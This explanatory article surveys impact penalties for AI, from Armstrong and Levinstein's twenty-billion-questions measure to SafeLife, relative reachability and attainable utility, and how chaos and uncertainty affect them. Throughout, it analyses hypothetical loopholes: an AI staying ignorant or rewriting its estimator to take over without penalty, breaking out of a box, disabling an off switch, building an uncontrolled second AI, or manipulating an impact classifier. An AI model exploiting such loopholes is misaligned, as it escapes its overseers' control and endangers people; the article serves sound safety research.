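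Their method shows that an AI could steer a process it can't predict far ahead by repeatedly observing and correcting it. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) explores a theory of control beyond the limit of prediction. The penalty could miss such steering if the AI evaluates each correction separately. Suppose each of 72 hourly corrections makes landfall one percentage point more likely. Each evaluation would find a gap of only 0.01, although together the corrections raise the chance by 72 points. Armstrong and Levinstein's R compares a world with the AI on to a world with it off, so it includes all 72 corrections, provided the AI's forecast accounts for those it will make later.

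### Whether the AI gains by not knowing

If the penalty rises with what the AI can foresee, the AI may score higher by not finding out what its actions will cause. For example, opening Chappell's magic box has a penalty of 0 as long as the AI thinks doing so is equally likely to cause or prevent an atrocity. If opening the box earns 0.9 points and μ is 2, the AI therefore scores 0.9.

Now suppose the AI can examine the box first. If it learns that opening the box will cause the atrocity, the chance is 1 with the box open and 0 with it closed. If it learns the opposite, the chances are reversed. In either case R is 1, opening the box scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the AI leaves it closed. Examining the box therefore reduces its score from 0.9 to 0, so the AI would prefer not to look. (It would also leave the box closed after learning that opening it would prevent the atrocity, because R does not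 distinguish good changes from bad ones.)

This incentive can reverse when an effect has a known direction. Suppose a plan worth 0.9 points has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would not otherwise happen. Without investigating, the AI expects a gap of 0.1 and a score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it can investigate without losing points, it finds nine times in ten that the plan is harmless and scores 0.9. Otherwise it abandons the plan and scores 0. Its average score is then 0.81, which is higher than 0.7, so it investigates. The AI would check whether a chemical is poisonous if it already suspected this, but would avoid learning the direction of an effect that seemed equally likely to go either way.

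Learning a fact about the world can reduce the total variation distance, on average, only if the AI uses that fact to choose a different act.

Designers could remove the reward for ignorance by fixing the forecasts at the start. The AI would then use what it knew when it was switched on to calculate R for its whole plan, including anything it might learn along the way. Looking inside the box would incur no penalty. But the plan "look inside, then open the box whatever it contains" would still have a gap of 0, because the starting forecast gives an atrocity a 50% chance either way. The AI could open the box knowing that it would cause an atrocity, and incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein write of changes that someone could predict in advance, but they don't specify when the AI should make the prediction.

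In the version with an ideal reasoner, the AI could not lower its penalty by staying ignorant, for example by refusing to look inside the box, because it would know that the ideal reasoner could tell what the box does. But this version can also penalise harmless disturbances of the weather.

An AI could also change its own probability estimates. Suppose it considers replacing its estimator with one that always reports a gap of 0, so that it can take over the world without a penalty. If it judges this plan with its present estimator, it foresees the takeover and a gap close to 1, and rejects the plan. The argument that a low-impact AI would protect its own commitment relies on this reasoning. The argument fails if the designers define R as whatever number the estimator produces at the time, because the AI can then foresee a takeover with a penalty of 0.

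It is harder to stop an AI from avoiding information than from falsifying it. An AI that has never examined the box can decide not to, and its present estimator will not flag that decision. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention the broader concern that R is not a utility function over outcomes, because the AI calculates it from its own beliefs. They cite an argument that an agent with any goal of this kind will try to change that goal if it can. They left open what such goals would become, which Armstrong planned to study in later papers.

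### When no value of μ works

The AI is useful only if some modest plan scores better than both idleness and every drastic plan. Let u₁ and R₁ be the goal score and gap of the modest plan, and u₂ and R₂ those of the drastic one. If idleness scores 0 and the drastic plan has the larger gap, μ must satisfy

(u₂ − u₁)/(R₂ − R₁) < μ < u₁/R₁.

Below this range the AI prefers the drastic plan to the modest one, and above it the AI prefers to do nothing. Suppose the modest plan has a goal score of 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, while the drastic plan has a score and a gap of 1. Then the AI chooses the modest plan for any μ between about 0.14 and 3. But if the modest plan's gap is 0.95, μ must be above 2 and also below about 0.95, which is impossible. As the designers lower μ from a high value, the AI switches directly from doing nothing to the drastic plan.

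Armstrong and Levinstein think this could easily happen. If people can see that a powerful AI has done something, they will report and discuss it, and the news may affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict some of these effects, even a harmless act could have a large R, leaving no safe range for μ. They call this the central failure of adjusting μ. Improvements in the AI's forecasting could also eliminate a safe range that existed when the designers tested it.

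### Leaving the message out of the penalty

Designers usually know more about the effects they want than about all those they fear. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the AI's intended output from the penalty. Let O be the message that the AI sends. If the AI is off, another device sends a random message, so that O is possible in both cases. The penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|.

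The penalty now compares a world in which the AI sent this message with a world in which the AI was off and the random device happened to send the same one. In the oracle example, researchers in both worlds read "yes", prove the theorem and develop the new source of energy, so the gap is 0 and the oracle can answer. If the oracle also broke out of its box, the breakout would happen only in the world with the AI on, so the penalty would include it. The oracle also loses its reason to interfere with the research, because interfering would now create a gap instead of closing one.

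Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether an exemption of this kind achieved anything that simpler precautions did not, such as giving the AI a goal that ends after an hour, limiting its output to a fixed number of bits and blowing up the rest of the computer. Christiano replied that an AI trying to obtain a reward signal within the hour might break out and kill everyone to secure it, and that the penalty would count against doing so. He described the idea as a formal version of "stay in the box" and was very sceptical that anyone could prevent the AI from choosing its answer maliciously.

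The remaining danger lies in the message. Because the penalty exempts everything that follows from O, the AI has no reason to prefer the safer of two messages that serve its goal equally well. A "yes" or "no" gives it little room to cause harm, although the Turing machine example shows that even one word can matter. A long message could contain a persuasive lie or a design for a machine with a hidden function. Armstrong and Levinstein state that the output can still be very dangerous.

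Long messages also distort the baseline, which is the world with the AI off. A random device has about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of producing a particular 1,000-bit message. If the AI has to imagine that it was off and a coherent design appeared anyway, sabotage or a prank is a far more likely explanation than luck. The baseline would then contain a saboteur or prankster, and the AI would be trying to make the actual world resemble it.

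Armstrong and Levinstein also propose putting something else in the box, such as a person or a chatbot, to write a coherent message if the AI stays off. Without an exemption from the penalty, the AI would then try to imitate the chatbot perfectly. So they condition the penalty on a successful result instead of on the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or a random draw picks one if the AI is off. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares a world with the AI to one without it, with the owners making this announcement in both.

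In the second world the owners got lucky, which happens one time in a thousand. The AI can make that success more likely, but the rest of the world should look as it would after a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call an AI in this role a "probability pump". If it forced the owners to make a false announcement, the share prices would not match those in the lucky world. The method requires a success that could plausibly happen without the AI, so it works much better for choosing a stock than for curing a disease that nobody knows how to treat.

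Exempting everything that follows from a completed task would be simpler but would allow too much, as Arbital points out. If the task is to paint cars pink, the exemption covers people noticing the colour, but also the spread of paint made of self-replicating machines. Arbital considers allowing only the consequences that most ways of completing the task would have. But people want an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant to release less radiation than a typical shutdown might.

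Arbital also suggests a more limited use for the measure, in which the AI would list the largest expected effects of a plan and its operators would decide which to allow. Before answering the question about the Turing machine, the oracle would have to tell its operators that a "yes" would probably lead to a new source of energy, which would reveal the answer.

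## What later side-effect methods kept and what has been tested

Armstrong and Levinstein did not test any of their definitions of impact, and Naiff and Goel, who reviewed the field in 2023, describe the twenty-billion-questions penalty only as a proposal. Researchers have tested other measures of side effects, mostly in small simulated worlds between 2018 and 2020. Some of these measures follow Armstrong's rule of estimating first and subtracting afterwards. Others compare single worlds, which gives the same result in a test world where nothing is random.

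### A comparison of distributions that runs

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife score compares the distribution of outcomes with the agent to a baseline distribution in which the agent never acts. Estimating a distribution would normally take many runs, but they use one run with the agent and one without it, and average each over 1,000 successive boards. This assumes the process is ergodic, meaning one long run passes through each kind of board about as often as many separate runs would. They think the assumption is safe in SafeLife because patterns either settle down or die back and regrow in far fewer than 1,000 steps.

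The shortcut can fail in other worlds. If a coin toss permanently decides whether a square is on or off, the forecast is 50% with or without the agent. But in any one run the square is on for all 1,000 boards or off for all of them, so half the time the average with the agent and the average without it differ by the maximum amount. Averaging over time removes variation that comes and goes, like daily weather, but it keeps the lasting results of chance, such as which town a hurricane destroyed. This could happen in SafeLife too. If an agent nudges a pattern that grows chaotically before it freezes, the board may freeze into a different arrangement, and the score would count the whole difference.

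One group of levels tests how well an agent handles chaos. The agent has to pass two kinds of pattern to reach an exit. The yellow pattern is random and soon grows back if the agent walks through it, while the green pattern repeats a fixed cycle and is fragile. Both kinds of damage look similar at first. Averaged over 1,000 boards, the yellow damage should nearly vanish, apart from sampling error, while the green damage remains.

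Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing, because it takes a lot of computation and an agent trained on it would learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. They trained some agents with a simpler penalty, which took away λ points for every square that differed from its starting state and returned them if the agent restored the square. On levels without random elements, λ = 1 gave a reasonable compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger values of λ, the agents tended to do nothing.

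The penalty worked much worse on levels with random elements. The board drifted from its starting state by itself, so agents lost many points early on, and the noise drowned out the task reward. The penalty also made agents disturb the yellow patterns more, because destroying new growth brought the board closer to how it began. In an otherwise empty region, an agent would rather destroy the "spawners", squares that create new life at random, than let them work. This resembles Yudkowsky's fear that an AI would force the world back onto its old path. The experiment does not isolate the cause, though, because the penalty had two faults: it compared single boards, and its baseline treated all natural change as a side effect.

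*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also compared distributions only in testing, using the time-averaged score. For training, it used a simpler signal, the penalty that SafeLife can produce at each step, to train a separate safety agent meant to work across different tasks.

### Whether the agent could still go back

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides the design of an impact penalty into two choices, the baseline state and the measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the deviation, where β weights the penalty, as μ does.

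The simplest of their measures asks whether the agent could still get to the baseline state. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. Then

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where γ is a number such as 0.99, so that quicker routes count for more. The result is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Unreachability is 1 − reach(current state, baseline state).

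Chaos would keep unreachability at its maximum, because nobody can put every air molecule back. Unreachability also stayed at its maximum in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, which involved no chaos. In that test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can reach the square just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability was 1 whatever the agent did, because the belt had moved on. The agent therefore behaved much like one with no penalty. It passed the test because it left the sushi alone, as the designers wanted, but the penalty wasn't the reason it did so.

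Relative reachability asks how many states the agent has lost access to. It averages

max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

over every state s. Take a room with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the state with both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 if any number of steps is allowed. Breaking both vases leaves only one state within reach and costs 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases, which gives the agent no reason to spare the second vase.

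This measure still depends on the agent being able to return to exact states. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that nearly every state an agent visits in a random environment is unique, which makes such measures hard to use there. Krakovna and colleagues define a version in which the agent gets credit for reaching a state similar to s. This serves the same purpose as coarse-graining, but someone has to choose the measure of similarity. The exact measure was also impractical for anything larger than the small grids that Krakovna and colleagues used, because it requires a value for every pair of states.

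### Branching off one step ago

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its last action, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for offsetting, because the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

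It also leaves little time for chaotic divergence, since the two worlds were identical one step earlier. But many effects take longer to appear. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. The penalty therefore compares the two branches further into the future, assuming the agent does nothing more. These continuations are called inaction rollouts, and the longer they are, the more the branches diverge through chaos.

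The result depends on the order of averaging and subtracting. Suppose a hurricane will permanently destroy one of ten towns, each equally likely, and the penalty is the average loss across the ten towns.

| Agent's action | One rollout compared with one rollout | Each branch averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the air by accident | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sends the hurricane to the third town | 0.09 | 0.09 |

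As in the earlier hurricane example, only the method that averages first distinguishes the accident from the aimed hurricane. Aiming the hurricane lowers the third town's chance of surviving from 0.9 to 0, which gives 0.9/10 = 0.09.

Krakovna and colleagues' experiments do not test this difference. Their method of estimating reachability and their step-by-step formula for the rollouts both assumed a deterministic world, and the agent used a perfect model to predict what would happen if it did nothing. They left the stepwise baseline out of one test because its world was not deterministic.

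In the worlds that were tested, each type of agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the scores are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted behaviour. In the sushi test, relative reachability scored 0 with the starting state as baseline, because the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. With either of the other baselines it scored close to 1. In another test, the agent had to rescue a vase from a belt. Some versions that used the baseline of never acting put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, but every version with the stepwise baseline left it safe.

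These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty and each test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted, a measure that designers of a powerful AI would not have.

The stepwise baseline also has a weakness that comparing AI on with AI off avoids. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so the penalty doesn't count spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if an AI has built a nuclear reactor but not its safety systems, stopping now means a radiation leak, so preventing the leak counts as an impact. If the baseline is instead a world in which the AI was never turned on, there is no reactor and no leak, so adding the safety systems lowers the penalty.

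However, the stepwise penalty would still apply to an agent that steers a storm through many small corrections. In the earlier example, each of 72 corrections made landfall one percentage point more likely. The agent is penalized for each correction as it makes it, so the total penalty is the same as for a single change of 72 points.

### Expected success at other goals

In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty based on attainable utility, which is how well the agent could do at a range of other goals. Designers choose a set of reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. In Naiff and Goel's notation, with ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

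Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Each Q is an average over everything that might happen next, so the agent estimates before it subtracts, as Armstrong wanted. Suppose each of the ten goals is for a different one of the ten towns to survive, and the agent can do nothing more about the hurricane once it has acted. If the agent accidentally disturbs the air, every Q is 0.9, the same as after doing nothing, so the penalty is 0. If the agent sends the hurricane to the third town, that town's Q falls by 0.9 and the other nine rise by 0.1 each. The absolute differences add up to 1.8, and dividing by 9, the sum of the ten original values, gives a penalty of 0.2.

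Half of this penalty comes from the nine towns that are now safe, because the absolute value counts gains in ability as well as losses. Counting gains can matter for safety. Krakovna and colleagues ran a test with an off switch. Among agents with the baseline of never acting, some that were penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

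Attainable utility can also differ from a forecast of what the agent will actually do. If the agent has begun to steer the hurricane towards a town but could still turn it away, its ability to save the town has not changed, so the penalty appears only when the agent takes a step it can't undo. A forecast would include the town's destruction from the beginning.

### Methods that compare before they average

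*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks later. To avoid blaming the agent for events it did not cause, the method compares the agent's situation with the result of a baseline policy that the designers have to supply to represent what happens by default.

Suppose a later task would take Nₐ steps from the agent's situation and N_b steps from the baseline. In the form Naiff and Goel give, the credit for that task is the expected value of

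γ^max(Nₐ − N_b, 0) × γ^N_b, which equals γ^max(Nₐ, N_b).

The agent gets credit according to the slower of the two, and the method averages after making this comparison. Suppose the task takes either one step or three, with equal probability, from both situations, and γ is 0.9. Averaging each situation separately gives 0.81 for both. But if the two numbers of steps vary independently, the slower one is three steps 75% of the time, and the average credit is only 0.77. The agent loses credit although it has not made the task any harder. This can't happen in a deterministic world, and the paper proves that the method avoids interference, such as taking the sushi off the belt, only for the deterministic case.

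Naiff and Goel consider a 2022 penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues very similar to twenty billion questions. It uses a list of measured features and a distance dₜ between the agent's world and the baseline at time t. At each step the agent pays γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ, the growth in this distance. When the payments are added up with the usual discounting, everything in between cancels, and only the final distance remains:

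γᵀd_T, if the two worlds start out the same.

An agent could move the world 0.9 away from the baseline and then bring it back to within 0.01. With γ = 1, the first move would add 0.9 to its penalty and the second would subtract 0.89, leaving a total of 0.01. Under Armstrong's rule of taking the maximum over time, the penalty would be 0.9. The first penalty also measures distances between individual outcomes, so chaotic changes in the features would count toward it unless the features were too coarse to reflect them.

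| Method | What it compares | Baseline | When it averages over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Probability of each cell | AI never comes on | Before comparing |
| SafeLife score | How often each square holds each object | Agent never acts | Before, but over a single run |
| Relative reachability | Ease of reaching each state | Starting state, never acting, or one step of inaction | Before for later events, but it starts from two single states |
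| Attainable utility | Expected success at other goals | One step of inaction | Before |
| Future tasks | Steps needed for later tasks | A default policy | After |
| Griffin and colleagues | Lists of features | A chosen baseline state | After |

### Whether world states are the wrong thing to compare

Some supporters of attainable utility think comparing states of the world was a mistake from the start. On their view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. If stars that nobody can ever reach swapped places, the universe would be very different, but nobody would mind. Being locked in a room changes hardly anything physical, but it matters a great deal to the person inside. People can judge impact without knowing what the world is made of, so a $20,000 bonus feels as important to someone who has never heard of atoms as it does to a physicist.

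This is a plausible account of why people care about some changes and ignore others. It also suggests a way to cope with chaos. Every act changes where some air molecules end up, so an agent can't preserve the exact state of the world, but it may be just as easy to own an unbroken vase in one future as in another.

The objection is weaker against twenty billion questions than against a comparison of exact worlds, because designers would leave unreachable stars off the list of questions. They would still have to choose what to measure, but with attainable utility they have to choose the set of goals instead. Attainable utility also measures what the AI can achieve, which may differ from what people can achieve.

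An AI could exploit this difference by building a second AI. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Armstrong that a penalty on increases in an agent's own power does not stop it from creating a more powerful agent that it doesn't control. The first agent's abilities stay about the same, so its penalty is small, and the second agent has no penalty at all. The first agent could also keep its penalty small by persuading a person to act for it. A penalty on losses of ability doesn't have this loophole, but a very powerful agent could do great harm while remaining able to reach most of its goals.

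A penalty based on twenty billion questions doesn't depend on which AI acts. If a second AI takes over factories, the forecasts of share prices and sewage change as much as if the first had done it. Naiff and Goel expect growing power to weaken this penalty too, but less than it weakens penalties based on reachability.

### Cooling a data centre in a chaotic atmosphere

Researchers have turned Arbital's weather example into test cases for impact penalties. In one, an AI that has to cool a data centre can do nothing, cool the building in the ordinary way, or start an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. All three lead to completely different positions for the air molecules, but a good penalty should still let the AI choose ordinary cooling.

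Forecasts of average temperatures can be used to distinguish ordinary cooling from an ice age, because ordinary cooling barely changes the forecasts. Attainable utility can also be used to distinguish them if the set of goals includes one that an ice age would make harder, such as growing wheat in Canada.

The other case is harder. The AI can run the cooling system normally, which changes where some hurricanes go, or it can direct hurricanes at industrial countries until they stop emitting greenhouse gases. The total number of hurricanes is about the same either way, so, as with the planned lightning strike, the designers need forecasts of where hurricanes strike or of the damage they do. These are thought experiments that test definitions rather than working systems.

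### Learning from people what counts as impact

Naiff and Goel suggest that an AI could learn a measure of impact from human judgements. They expect people to agree more about impact than about values. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, whatever they thought of it. Where people disagree about impact, designers could cautiously use the highest rating anyone gives.

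For language models, Naiff and Goel propose adding this at a late stage, when a model already knows much about the world. People would rate the effects of its actions, and a separate classifier could learn from the ratings so that the training does not alter what the model believes. They see a rough precedent in the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which declined some conversations by saying it was not designed for them, a reply they compare to doing nothing. People had found many ways around those refusals, and Naiff and Goel warn that a model might also learn to manipulate an impact classifier. They did not test the proposal.

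The raters, like the designers of a formula, would have to choose between judging single outcomes and comparing distributions. If they see only what happened after an action, they may rate a harmless act as high-impact because a hurricane happened to follow it. To compare distributions, they would have to rate what the AI could have predicted with and without the action, so they would depend on the AI to report its forecasts honestly.

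Naiff and Goel also want researchers to test penalties in toy worlds that the agent can only partly observe and must predict with an imperfect model. An experimenter could then improve the model and see whether the penalty still penalizes the same acts. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of inaction, so their tests could not show what happens to a penalty when an agent learns to predict more.
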